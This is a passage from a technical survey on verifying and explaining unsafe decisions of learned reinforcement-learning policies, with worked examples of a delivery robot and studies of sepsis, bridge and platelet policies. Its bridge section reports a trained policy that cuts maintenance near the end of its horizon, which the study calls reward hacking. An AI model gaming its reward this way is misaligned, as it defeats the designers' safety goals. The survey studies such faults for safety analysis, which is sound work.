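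To find a minimal subsystem of an MDP, the program also needs a variable for each state-action pair, and it selects one action in every non-target state it keeps. It has to choose states and actions together because the most dangerous policy does not always have the smallest subsystem. It also needs constraints that exclude loops that never reach a target state. An action that always returns to the same state gives the constraint p ≤ p, which p = 1 satisfies, so without these constraints the solver could assign a probability of 1 to reaching harm from a state that never leads to it.

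In the robot's MDP, the first solution happens to match the trained policy, which picks short at the start and fast on the ledge. If the engineer then blocks short, the solver returns long, hurry and fast, with an unsafe probability of 1 · 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.10. The trained robot never picks long or hurry, so this counterexample is not evidence against it. The MDP would still contain this counterexample even if the robot's policy were long, careful and fast, which has an unsafe probability of only 0.025.

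Sometimes no memoryless policy could produce the paths in an MDP counterexample. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a search that finds three paths with a combined probability of 0.76, which exceeds the bound of 0.75. To follow them, a policy must take one action on its first visit to the initial state, another on its second and the original action again on its third, which a memoryless network cannot do.

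MDP counterexamples are more useful during training, when the policy is still changing. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use them as small simulators for further training the agent. They build an abstract MDP from the agent's experience by grouping visited states and estimating transition probabilities from observed frequencies. The optimiser then selects its own policy, with a smaller penalty for including actions that the agent currently values highly. This favours behaviour the agent is likely to show, but doesn't guarantee that the agent would behave that way.

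The abstract models in Ji and Filieri's four test environments had between 30 and 149 states, and solving the optimisation problem took between 0.08 and 3.9 seconds on average. With randomly chosen blocking clauses, they obtained an average of 6 to 21 counterexamples per round of offline training, depending on the environment. The solving times are encouraging for small abstractions, but they are not evidence that the exact method would work on chains with millions of states.

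For large models, even a minimal list of states may be too long to read. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) looks for the smallest set of commands in the model's source code sufficient to violate the bound. In the robot's PRISM model, this set would be two of the six commands, the ones for short and fast. Solvers often found small sets quickly but could not prove that they were the smallest. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) argues that a set of commands does not compactly describe the decisions needed to reach the error, and represents them as decision trees.

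### Adversarial inputs and failing tests

An adversarial input is an observation that someone has altered slightly to make a network choose a different action. Suppose the robot used a camera, and a small mark on the lens made it pick hurry in the corridor. The altered image would show that the network is sensitive to small changes, but it would not be a counterexample in the induced chain, which contains only the observations that the model produces. In the robot's actual counterexample, the robot correctly observes that it is at the start and picks short.

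A failing test is a run that ended in harm. It requires no model, but it gives no probability. Many tests together can refute a bound statistically and help check a counterexample. Ábrahám and colleagues mention model-based testing, in which engineers adapt counterexamples from a model into test cases for the real system. For example, engineers could send the robot down the short route many times and count how often it strays onto the ledge. If the frequency were far from 0.2, the model would need correcting.

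### Which studies of learned policies compute counterexamples

Zhou and Li compute minimal path sets for the induced chain of a learned policy, so their counterexamples concern the policy itself. But they derive the policy by solving the MDP with a learned reward and do not train a neural network. Ji and Filieri do train neural networks in two of their environments, but their minimal counterexamples come from the abstract MDP.

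The sepsis and bridge studies check neural policies without isolating a counterexample. In the sepsis study, Gross's list of what COOL-MC adds to Storm does not include a search for minimal counterexamples. In the bridge study, *COOL-MC* reports a 3.55% probability of bridge failure under the trained policy. If the bound were 3%, this figure would prove a violation, but an engineer would still have to find which part of the chain accounts for a failure probability above 3%.

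A counterexample takes into account how likely the policy is to reach each state, as well as how likely harm is from there. A list of the states with the highest unsafe probability would leave out how often the policy reaches them. A state from which harm is 90% likely contributes at most 0.0009 to the total probability of harm if the policy reaches it in one run out of a thousand.

None of these studies computes a minimal subsystem for the chain induced by a neural policy. The definition applies to such a chain because it is an ordinary Markov chain, but size is an obstacle. The bridge policy's chain for the failure query has 27,856 states, more than the 15,875 in the protocol model on which the exact method was tested, so a heuristic is more realistic. Ábrahám and colleagues report that some heuristics have handled chains with billions of states, but those methods store the chain in a compressed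 symbolic form, whereas COOL-MC builds it one state at a time by running the network.

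## Finding the decisions responsible for the risk

On the path in the delivery robot's smallest counterexample, the policy chooses short at s0 and fast at s2. The counterexample doesn't show which decision an engineer should change, because it leaves out the actions the policy did not choose. To find out, the engineer has to return to the MDP and substitute counterfactual actions, such as long for short or slow for fast.

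### The last action and the most visited state

One simple rule is to change the last action before the harm. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, ask a language model to replace such actions, and they note that this repairs only failures that a change one step earlier can fix. For the robot, the rule replaces fast with slow on the ledge, where both options are bad. The robot reaches the ledge in 24% of its runs, and slow leads to harm in 45% of those, so the unsafe probability is 0.24 · 0.45 = 0.108, which is still above the bound of 0.08.

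The decisive mistake can come much earlier. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for braking to prevent a collision. They use the term "losing set" for the states from which harm is unavoidable. The robot's ledge is outside this set because the robot can still get off it safely, but no action there removes much of the risk.

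Another rule is to change the decision at the state that the policy visits most often within the critical subsystem. For the robot, this rule selects s0 only because every run starts there, although s0 happens to be the right choice. In a chain without loops, no state has more expected visits than the initial one. Suppose the policy were long, hurry and fast, with an unsafe probability of 0.10. Each run would then visit s0 and s1 once, so the rule would produce a tie. Yet changing long to short would raise the risk to 0.18, while changing hurry to careful would lower it to 0.025.

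### Measuring the effect of a change

The effect of a change depends on how often the policy makes the decision and on how much safer the new action is. Let x(s) be the unsafe probability from state s under the old policy. Let q(s, a) be the unsafe probability if the system takes action a in s once and follows the old policy afterwards:

q(s, a) = Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summed over the next states s′

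If a new policy picks action π′(s) in each state s, then:

new unsafe probability − old unsafe probability = Σ N′(s) · [q(s, π′(s)) − x(s)], summed over all states s

Here N′(s) is the expected number of visits to s in one run of the new policy. A state whose action stays the same contributes nothing, because q and x are then equal.

This holds because the changes in x from state to state along a run of the new policy add up to the last value minus the first. The first value is the old unsafe probability. The last value is 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 otherwise, so its average over many runs is the new unsafe probability. A step from s changes x by q(s, π′(s)) − x(s) on average, and a run takes N′(s) such steps on average.

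Reinforcement learning researchers call this identity the performance difference lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002) and proves the discounted-reward version with the same kind of sum. Unsafe probabilities are not discounted, and *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a version for that case, which uses the expected number of visits to the states that a run eventually leaves for good.

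For the trained robot, the three possible single changes have these effects:

| Change | Expected visits | Change in risk at the state | Effect on the total | New unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2: fast to slow | 0.24 | 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.012 | 0.108 |
| s0: short to long | 1 | 0.025 − 0.12 = −0.095 | −0.095 | 0.025 |
| s1: careful to hurry | 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.025 = +0.075 | +0.06 | 0.18 |

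Only the change at s0 brings the robot's risk under its bound. The change on the ledge has little effect because the robot is rarely there and going slow is only slightly safer than going fast.

The two repairs together reduce the unsafe probability by less than the sum of their separate effects, −0.012 and −0.095. A robot that takes the long route reaches the ledge in only 5% of its runs, so the total effect is −0.095 + 0.05 · (−0.05) = −0.0975. The new unsafe probability is 0.0225, not the 0.013 that the sum would give. An engineer who ranks changes by their separate effects should therefore recompute the ranking after each repair.

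Because expected visits are never negative, the identity also implies that the total risk cannot rise if no new action has a higher q than its state's old x. This holds however many decisions the engineer changes at once.

The formula requires every run of the new policy to end. Suppose a repair makes the robot wait on the ledge forever. The robot would never fall, but the formula would show no benefit, because waiting leaves the robot on the ledge, where the old policy's risk is 0.5, so q equals x.

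A counterfactual action may lead to states outside the induced chain, and the tool then has to run the network in those states before it can compute q. There can also be many candidate actions. The bridge policy's chain for the failure query has up to 62 alternative actions in each state, which allows up to 1.7 million single changes.

### Avoidable and unavoidable risk

The safest possible policy for the robot is long, careful and slow, with an unsafe probability of 0.0225. No policy in this MDP can do better, so a repair can remove at most 0.0975 of the trained policy's 0.12. If the bound were 0.02, no repair could meet it, and the engineer would have to change the robot, its surroundings or the bound.

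Comparing the learned blood-bank policy with the safest one in this way shows that nearly all of its risk of running out of platelets is avoidable. For sepsis, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the survival that any dosing policy can achieve in the model.

The avoidable risk can also be split among decisions. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) proves a form of the identity that compares a policy with the best one. For each state, it multiplies the policy's own expected number of visits by how much worse the policy's action is than the best action there, assuming optimal decisions afterwards. If harm has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, these products add up to the avoidable risk.

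If the robot takes the short route and then acts as safely as possible, its risk is 0.108, compared with 0.0225 for the long route. The decision at s0 therefore accounts for 0.0855. At s2, choosing fast instead of slow adds 0.05 to the risk, and the robot makes that choice 0.24 times per run, so s2 accounts for 0.012. The robot already takes the best action at s1, careful, so s1 accounts for nothing. These shares add up to exactly 0.0975, but they do not predict how much a single repair would lower the risk. Changing s0 alone lowers it by 0.095 rather than 0.0855, because the robot would still pick fast on the ledge.

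### Formal causes and shares of responsibility

Some researchers start from the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect. *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) defines a set of states as a strict cause of harm if, for each state in the set, harm is more probable among runs that reach that state before any other in the set than among all runs. This must hold under every policy that can reach that state before the others. A looser, global definition makes the same comparison only once for the whole set, using the runs that reach at least one of its states.

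The robot's ledge is a cause by both definitions. Under the trained policy, half of the runs that reach it end in a fall, compared with 12% of all runs. The corridor fails the test because only 2.5% of the runs through it end in a fall. This kind of test cannot detect a bad decision at the start, because every run visits the start and the two probabilities are therefore equal.

That makes probability-raising causes a poor guide to which action to change. Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek recommend strict causes for finding states that a system should avoid, and for the robot they correctly identify the ledge. The engineer still has to find the decision that leads there. The paper mentions PHL, a logic for MDPs that comes closer to identifying that decision because it can compare the probability of harm under policies that take a given action with the probability under policies that don't.

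Other researchers divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average difference it makes over all orders in which the contributors could join. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses this method to define the responsibility of players in a game. Mu and Najib (2026) extend the approach to agents that act under uncertainty in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They measure a group's contribution by fixing its behaviour and assuming that all the other agents do their best to prevent the harm.

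In Mu and Najib's example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, giving a crash probability of 0.12. Mu and Najib divide the avoidable part, 0.88, between the cars. They assign 0.64 to the first and 0.24 to the second because the first had the better chance of stopping.

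Mu and Najib define shares for agents, but the same calculation works if we treat each of the robot's decisions as an agent. Repairing the ledge first lowers the risk by 0.012, and then repairing the start lowers it by another 0.0855. In the opposite order, repairing the start lowers the risk by 0.095 and repairing the ledge lowers it by another 0.0025. Each decision's share is its average over the two orders, which is 0.09025 for the start and 0.00725 for the ledge. These shares again add up to 0.0975.

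This is a fair way to divide the avoidable risk when the order of repairs is arbitrary, but it takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of decisions and solve an MDP for each one, and 20 decisions have about a million subsets. The split by visits needs only the policy's chain and one calculation of the minimum risk. The individual shares are also hard to interpret, since no repair of the robot lowers its risk by 0.09025. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that responsibility values may rank events by importance even when the numbers themselves have no meaning.

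### Testing the decisions that could matter most

The methods so far start from a policy whose chain is already complete. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the MDP to decide where to query the network. For every state, the method computes the lowest and highest unsafe probabilities still possible given the decisions sampled so far. It then ranks states by how much the choice of action there can change the lowest possible risk. It queries the network in the top-ranked states, deletes the actions the network did not choose, and repeats. It can stop when the two probabilities are nearly equal in every state.

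For the robot, the ranking values are 0.0855 at the start, 0.0675 in the corridor and 0.05 on the ledge. The first query returns short, which raises the lowest possible risk to 0.108. This proves that the policy violates its bound, regardless of what the network does in other states. The corridor ranks second even though the policy makes the right choice there, because the ranking is calculated before that choice is known and measures how much it could matter.

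Pranger and colleagues first tested networks that had to cross a small grid without slipping into lava. For a network trained from a single starting position, 33 queries were enough to sort all 196 states into 145 safe and 51 unsafe ones. When they chose states at random, they had to query almost every state. A second network, trained from random starting positions, was safe in every state where it was possible to be safe.

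They also tested drone policies that other researchers had designed to be safe, on a model with 25,517 states. A state counted as safe if the drone avoided buildings and stayed within the boundaries with probability at least 0.95. Five noise levels represented the uncertain effect of wind. At the three lowest, the policies were safe wherever possible. At the two highest, they were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where safe behaviour was possible. Random testing with a budget of 50,000 queries found an average of 613 and 1,120 failed tests at these two levels, but a failed test does not show whether another policy could have avoided the failure.

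In a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, grouping similar states and testing a fifth of each group cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, with groups of 25 states on average. The results are no longer guaranteed, however, because an unsafe decision may be among the untested states.

These results are good evidence that a few well-chosen queries can replace many random ones. But the method needs the full MDP, so it loses the memory savings of building only the chain. It also covers every state in the model, including those the policy never reaches from its usual start. Some of the 51 unsafe grid states may therefore contribute nothing to the risk of a normal run.

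### The smallest change that meets the bound

An engineer may care less about ranking decisions than about finding the smallest set of changes that makes the policy acceptable. *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual strategy as a policy that meets the bound and is as close as possible to the original. The distance is the sum of the number of states in which the policy changes, the average change over all states and the largest change in any one state. Policies may choose actions at random, so a change can be a shift in probabilities.

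The main example is a loan applicant who gives up easily. The probability of rejection, counting quitting as rejection, is 0.411, above the bound of 0.2. The counterfactual strategy changes only what the applicant does when the bank asks for a revised application, lowering the probability of quitting from 0.7 to 0.14. The visit-weighted identity confirms the result. The applicant reaches this point with probability 0.475, and the change lowers the probability of rejection after it from 0.76 to 0.312. The total probability of rejection therefore falls by 0.475 · 0.448 ≈ 0.213, to about 0.198.

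The delivery robot would have to pick the long route with a probability of at least 0.04/0.095, or about 0.42. Changing the policy only at the ledge cannot meet the bound, and changing it in both states would increase the distance. This minimum leaves no safety margin, so a small error in the model could put the real robot over the bound. A network that always picks the same action in a given state would have to take the long route every time.

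Finding such a strategy is harder than evaluating a given change. The solver has to multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown risks, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so a solution that no small adjustment improves may not be the best one. Kobialka and colleagues tested randomly generated policies on models learned from four real datasets: two of loan applications, one of customers of a programming-skills test, and one of music-streaming sessions. No calculation on the loan or programming-test datasets took more than about five seconds.

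Results were much weaker on the streaming models, which had thousands of states. For bounds between 0.17 and 0.33, where the problem was hardest, all 200 calculations timed out on every model built from at least half of the data. Even on the smallest streaming model, the solver found an optimal strategy in only 10 of 200 cases and proved in 188 that no policy could meet the bound. Calculations for bounds between 0.33 and 0.5 took seconds, but Kobialka and colleagues describe these problems as trivial. The paper's claim that the method is efficient on models with up to 10,000 states is therefore based mostly on easy or impossible cases.

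### Explaining a single run

After an accident, people often ask what would have prevented it. An MDP does not always contain enough information to answer this. Suppose the robot picked fast on the ledge and fell. The MDP gives the probability of a fall for each action, but not how the outcomes of the two actions are related. If every run that fails with slow would also fail with fast, slow would still have led to a fall with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If the outcomes are independent, the probability is 0.45, and under other assumptions it can be 0.

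*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Rodriguez, 2021) uses a causal model to determine how chance events would have turned out under different actions. It then searches for the best alternative that differs from the observed run in at most k actions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) addresses uncertainty in both the causal assumptions and the estimated probabilities. Counterfactual strategies don't need a causal model of this kind because they compare probabilities over all runs.

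*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses a simulator to search for action sequences that avoid an observed failure. It favours changes to recent actions, which people tend to prefer, and checks whether each sequence also works under other random conditions. For the robot, the preference for recent changes favours a change at the ledge, but the check would reveal that slow still often fails. Explanations of single runs can help people understand an accident, but they are weak evidence about which decision to repair to meet a safety bound.

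### Two mistakes that each suffice

Changing one decision may not reduce the risk at all when two mistakes are each enough to cause harm. Suppose a second robot starts at a depot, where it can charge its battery or leave at once, and then drives down a ramp, where it can brake or coast. If it leaves at once, its battery is flat and it falls whatever it does on the ramp. If it charges, it falls only if it coasts. The trained policy leaves at once and would coast with either a flat or a charged battery, so the robot always falls. Charging and braking together would reduce the risk to 0, but either change alone leaves it at 1.

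The methods give these answers for the two robots:

| Method | Delivery robot | Robot on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Last action before harm | fast on the ledge | coasting with a flat battery |
| Most visited state | start | depot and flat-battery ramp, tied |
| Best single change | long at the start | none helps |
| Probability-raising cause | ledge | none |
| Share of avoidable risk, by visits | start 0.0855, ledge 0.012 | depot 1 |
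| Shapley share | start 0.09025, ledge 0.00725 | depot 0.5, charged ramp 0.5 |
| Importance ranking | start, corridor, ledge | depot and charged ramp, tied |
| Counterfactual strategy | long about 42% of the time | charge and brake, nearly always |

No probability-raising cause exists for the second robot because every state it visits has the same risk. The split by visits assigns everything to the depot, since the trained robot never reaches the ramp with a charged battery. If the engineer changes both decisions, the identity for the effect of a change instead assigns the whole improvement to braking, because charging alone would not have helped under the old policy. Both calculations give the correct total, but neither split is a good measure of blame.

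The Shapley value divides the risk equally, but this depends on what the calculation assumes about decisions outside the group it is measuring. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions for failing runs in systems without probabilities, such as this one. The optimistic version assumes that states outside the failing run act to prevent harm. The robot would then brake if it had charged, so the depot has all the responsibility. The pessimistic version assumes the opposite and gives half the responsibility to the depot and half to the charged ramp. The pessimistic answer is more useful here because the trained network would in fact coast.

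An older measure, which Baier, Klatt and colleagues also discuss, gives each decision a responsibility of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest set of changes that includes that decision and prevents the harm. Each of the robot's two mistakes gets 1/2. This measure can mislead in larger systems because it doesn't account for how many such sets a decision belongs to.

For repair, the counterfactual strategy and the importance ranking work best on this example, because both lead the engineer to the two faulty decisions. A counterexample from the induced chain cannot reveal both, because that chain does not contain the charged ramp. An engineer who uses only the chain would have to change the depot decision, see no improvement, and rebuild the chain to discover the second mistake. An engineer who discarded every change that had no immediate effect would never find the repair.

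## Explaining unsafe behaviour by input features

The delivery robot's most harmful decision is to pick short at the start. A neural network computes every action from the same weights, so an engineer can't look up that decision and correct it separately. Whatever leads the network to pick short may also lead to bad choices elsewhere. Feature-level methods look for the inputs that lead to a choice. Some measure how an input affects the unsafe probability, while others measure only how it affects the network's output.

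### Removing, shuffling and replacing an input

The first layer of a network multiplies each feature by a set of weights. Feature pruning sets all the weights of one feature to zero, so the feature can no longer affect the output. COOL-MC then rebuilds the induced chain with the altered network, and Storm recomputes the unsafe probability. The change in that probability is the feature's score. Zeroing the weights is equivalent to always setting the feature to 0, so the score depends on what 0 stands for. For a dose in millilitres, 0 means no dose, but it means an average dose if the engineer rescaled the inputs to have an average of 0.

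Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the observations, without changing the network, and counts how often the network then picks a different action. COOL-MC can do this for each state and record which feature matters most there. Because the tool does not rebuild the chain, the score measures changes in actions, not in risk.

Gradient saliency, |∂π(o)/∂fᵢ|, measures how fast the policy's output changes when feature fᵢ of the observation o changes very slightly. Computing it also leaves the chain unchanged. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) points out that an importance ranking can depend on the definition of a change in the output.

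Feature lumping replaces a range of values with one representative, as in the taxi test, where the network received fuel level 6 for every level from 6 to 10. Remapping is more general and replaces a value with any other the engineer chooses. Both change only the network's input, while the environment continues from the true state. The tool then rebuilds the chain and rechecks it.

The tool can also label each state with the action the policy picks there or with the feature that ranks first there, so that PCTL queries can refer to these labels. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*, combined explanations with model checking in this way. An engineer could ask, for example, how likely a treatment policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure:

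P=? (eventually (low_pressure and no_vasopressors))

In a related approach, *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* turns a user's question about a sequence of tasks into a formula and checks whether the trained policies can produce that sequence.

These methods can disagree about the same feature. Suppose the delivery robot's network also receives the number of minutes left before a deadline. This number lies between one and three in every state of the model and does not affect the chance of a fall. With fewer than five minutes left, the network picks *short* at the start and *fast* on the ledge. With five or more, it picks *long* and *slow* instead. It picks *careful* in the corridor either way.

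| Method | Value the network receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0 minutes | same actions, unsafe probability still 0.12 |
| Permutation | another value between 1 and 3 | same actions, score 0 |
| Saliency | almost the same value | score can be 0 |
| Lumping | 2 minutes in every state | same actions, unsafe probability still 0.12 |
| Remapping | 10 minutes | long and slow, unsafe probability 0.0225 |

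The deadline causes both risky choices, but remapping it reveals this only if the new value is suitable. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a feature is harmless.

Remapping is an intervention, and it supports a causal claim because the engineer changes one input, holds everything else in the model fixed and measures the effect on risk. Pruning is also an intervention, but its replacement value is always 0. Neither method can establish what would have happened in one particular accident. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* introduces a logic that can express questions about the effects of interventions and about what would have happened in a particular case, though the latter require an additional causal model.

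Any method that replaces values can also create observations that never occur. In the blood bank's model, total stock cannot exceed 30 units. If shuffling puts a value of 20 fresh units into a state that already has 25 older ones, the network receives an impossible stock of 45, and its output is not evidence of how it normally behaves. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a similar effect in networks with memory. Sampling the memory uniformly produced far more violations than sampling only values that real histories could produce, because most of the uniformly sampled values matched no possible history.

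### First tests on small tasks

*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) introduces VERINTER, a method for verified feature pruning. Gross and Spieker removed one feature from a trained policy in each of five environments. In collision avoidance, removing the x coordinate lowered the probability of avoiding a collision for 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. In the other four environments, removing a feature changed the measured probability by at most 0.01. One feature per environment is too few to rank the features, but the results show that some inputs are dispensable for a given requirement and others are not.

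In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) instead examined activity inside the network. They collected the states relevant to a requirement and built a graph whose links show how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated across those states. They then scored the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which gives high scores to neurons with strong links to other high-scoring neurons. Input features are neurons too, so they also receive scores.

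For a taxi that must complete two jobs, the model checker supplied 206 states, and the highest-ranked features were the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs. Pruning these features lowered the probability of completing both jobs from 1 to 0.25. The policy always picks the same action for the same input, so after pruning the taxi probably drives to one fixed place, which is correct a quarter of the time. Gross and Spieker conclude instead that it picks one of four destinations at random.

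The first job alone had 12 states. The top features were the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of completed jobs, and pruning all three lowered the probability of success to zero. Pruning the number of completed jobs cannot have contributed, because that number is already 0 until the job is done. The destination is the same in every first job, so it carries no information there, but setting its x-coordinate to 0 can still send the taxi to the wrong place. Pruning therefore measures how much the network depends on a feature's usual value, even when that value never varies.

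These checks confirm that at least some highly ranked features matter. They are weaker evidence for the ranking itself, because the comparison does not include pruning low-ranked features. Correlations across only 12 states are also a weak basis for ranking the neurons of a large network.

### The sepsis policy

In the sepsis model, derived from about 17,000 patient records, Gross first used Storm to compute the best and worst results any policy could achieve. Severe organ dysfunction here means a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a clinical scale of organ failure. High lactate means a value in the top quarter, and low blood pressure means a value in the bottom quarter.

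| Event | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without severe organ dysfunction | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ dysfunction | 0.4428 | – |
| Severe organ dysfunction with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Severe organ dysfunction with low blood pressure | 0.1865 | – |
| Low blood pressure | 0.5274 | – |
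| Death without severe organ dysfunction | 0.0504 | – |
| Death without low blood pressure | 0.0532 | – |

Treatment can therefore change survival in the model by at most 24 percentage points. The other limits include people who arrive with the condition, because the model's first step draws a patient from the recorded admissions. The 0.5274 for low blood pressure therefore does not mean that blood pressure drops in half of all patients despite the best treatment.

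Gross then trained a network to imitate the optimal policy computed by Storm, and trained it further by reinforcement learning with a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The final policy survives with probability 0.8751, the highest possible. Because the training used the optimal actions throughout, this result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can find such a policy unaided.

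Action labels show how the policy treats patients. It gives maximum fluids without vasopressors in 20.4% of states, but 54.1% of patients reach such a state. It gives the maximum dose of both in 2.8% of states, which 10.3% of patients reach. Counting states alone would therefore make the most aggressive treatment seem much rarer than it is. About 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors.

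The total fluid given in the previous four hours dominates the explanations among the 47 features. Pruning this feature lowers survival more than pruning any other, and it ranks first by permutation importance in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and calls this a weakness.

The policy cannot be improved within the model, so its reliance on past doses causes no additional deaths there. The network only has to distinguish about 700 fixed observations, and the previous dose may simply be a convenient way to do so. In another hospital, the same dose might accompany a different condition, and the policy might then choose badly. This is a reasonable concern, but the study does not test the policy on other patients.

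The permutation result also doesn't measure harm, because a different action may not be a worse one. Several actions can be equally good in a state, and the shield accepted any of them. Gross also reports that, with probability 1, the policy reaches a state where the previous dose ranks first. This adds little, since the previous dose ranks first in nearly all states.

A stronger test would replace the previous dose with other values recorded for patients in a similar condition and recompute survival. Another would run the policy on a model from a different hospital. Gross suggests retraining the network to rely less on the feature, but this could not raise survival in the present model, so its benefit would appear only in such a test.

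### The bridge policy

The policy in *COOL-MC*, the 2026 bridge study, has a 0.0355 probability of bridge failure over 20 years. The safest policy has a probability of 0, so all of this risk is avoidable in the model. The probability that some bridge reaches critical condition is 0.1191. The model's transition probabilities are partly invented.

The study's most informative experiment changes the year given to the policy network. The bridges share a budget that refills every four years, and the experiment replaces each year with the corresponding year of the final budget cycle. For example, years 0, 4, 8 and 12 become 16, and years 1, 5, 9 and 13 become 17. The episode still ends according to the true year. This remapping raises the failure probability to 0.0754, while remapping to other cycles leaves it at its original level. The number of years left does not affect how fast a bridge deteriorates,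 so the policy must be choosing less protective maintenance because of the year it receives.

This replacement is also well chosen because each false year has the same position in the four-year cycle as the true one, which keeps the two time features consistent. A second experiment fixed the position in the cycle regardless of the year, which gives the network contradictory inputs. The probability of exhausting the budget then ranged from 0.14 to 4.9 in a million. Gross infers that the policy spends cautiously at the start of a cycle and has not learned to use up its budget before the refill. However, this evidence is weaker because the input combinations are impossible and all the probabilities are tiny.

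Gross describes the policy's reaction to the final years as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The policy receives a reward for each year without a failure, minus maintenance costs. Failures after year 20 do not reduce the reward, so it encourages saving money on maintenance near the end. The experiment applies end-of-horizon behaviour to all 20 years, so it does not show how much of the original failure probability of 0.0355 arises in the final cycle. An engineer could use Storm to calculate the probability of failure before year 16 in the unaltered chain, then subtract it from the total.

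Saliency gives a less certain result. Averaged over 22,394 states, the score is 2.53 for the year, 2.41 for the position in the cycle and 1.46 for the budget. For the conditions of bridges 1, 2 and 3 it is 2.09, 1.28 and 0.88. Gross also calculated scores for states in which one bridge was in poor condition and the other two were in good condition:

| Bridge in poor condition | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
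|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | condition of bridge 1 (2.74) | year (1.71) | budget (1.49) |
| Bridge 2 | condition of bridge 1 (1.43) | budget (1.16) | condition of bridge 2 (1.11) |
| Bridge 3 | position in cycle (4.03) | year (3.06) | condition of bridge 1 (1.62) |

The condition of bridge 3 ranks only sixth when that bridge is the worst, the same as over all states. Gross concludes that the policy is biased towards bridge 1 and may neglect bridge 3. The scores are less clear than the ranks, because bridge 3's score rises from 0.88 to 1.23 when it is in poor condition. Bridge 2's score falls from 1.28 to 1.11 when that bridge is the worst, which is better evidence of a blind spot.

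A feature's saliency can differ greatly from its causal effect. One of the network's inputs is a flag that changes once, at the first step, and then stays the same for 20 years. The flag cannot explain any difference between later decisions, yet its average saliency score is 0.64, almost three quarters of the score for the condition of bridge 3. The score is based on a derivative, which measures what would happen if the flag changed slightly, even though such a change never occurs.

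The saliency of bridge 3's condition may also be low because the policy often gives that bridge major maintenance whatever its condition. The policy's most common action, chosen in 33.6% of states, is minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. Judging whether bridge 3 is neglected requires knowing how often it fails, but the study reports only the probability that any of the three bridges fails. Labelling the failures by bridge would settle this. It would also help in judging Gross's proposal to retrain with a network that treats all bridges alike, which could be a mistake if they deteriorate at different rates.

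Lumping the condition of bridge 1 into three values barely changed the failure probability, which went from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The network received 2 for grades 0 to 3, 5 for grades 4 to 6, and 7 for grades 7 to 9. This finding is compatible with the previous one, although they seem opposed, because the network can respond strongly to whether bridge 1 is good or bad without needing its exact grade. Replacing the condition with a constant would show whether the policy needs it at all.

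Gross infers that a rough inspection of bridge 1 would be enough, which holds if inspectors always choose the right group. An inspector who rates a grade 7 bridge as a 6 would change the network's input from 7 to 5, and the experiment did not include such errors. The experiment also covered only one bridge, and a policy whose risk is already above the lowest achievable level may not use detail that a better policy would.

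Changing all of the policy's full bridge replacements to major maintenance left the failure probability at 3.55%. Changing all of its minor maintenance to major maintenance raised the probability of exhausting the budget from about 1.2 to 22 in a million.

### The platelet policy

In the platelet study, also titled *COOL-MC*, the policy places an order each weekday. Platelets last five days, so the network receives the stock in five age groups, along with the day of the week, the pending order and the current phase of the day. Over 200 steps, or 100 days, the policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock and a 1.05% probability of filling the store completely.

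Pruning the input for the freshest stock raises the probability of running out by 1,048%, to about 0.33. Pruning the input for the second-freshest raises it by 883%, to about 0.29. Pruning the inputs for the two oldest groups or the day of the week lowers it by up to 30%. The oldest stock matters most for the risk of a full store, and pruning its input raises that probability by 37%. The importance of a feature therefore depends on the requirement, and an input that reduces one risk can slightly increase another.

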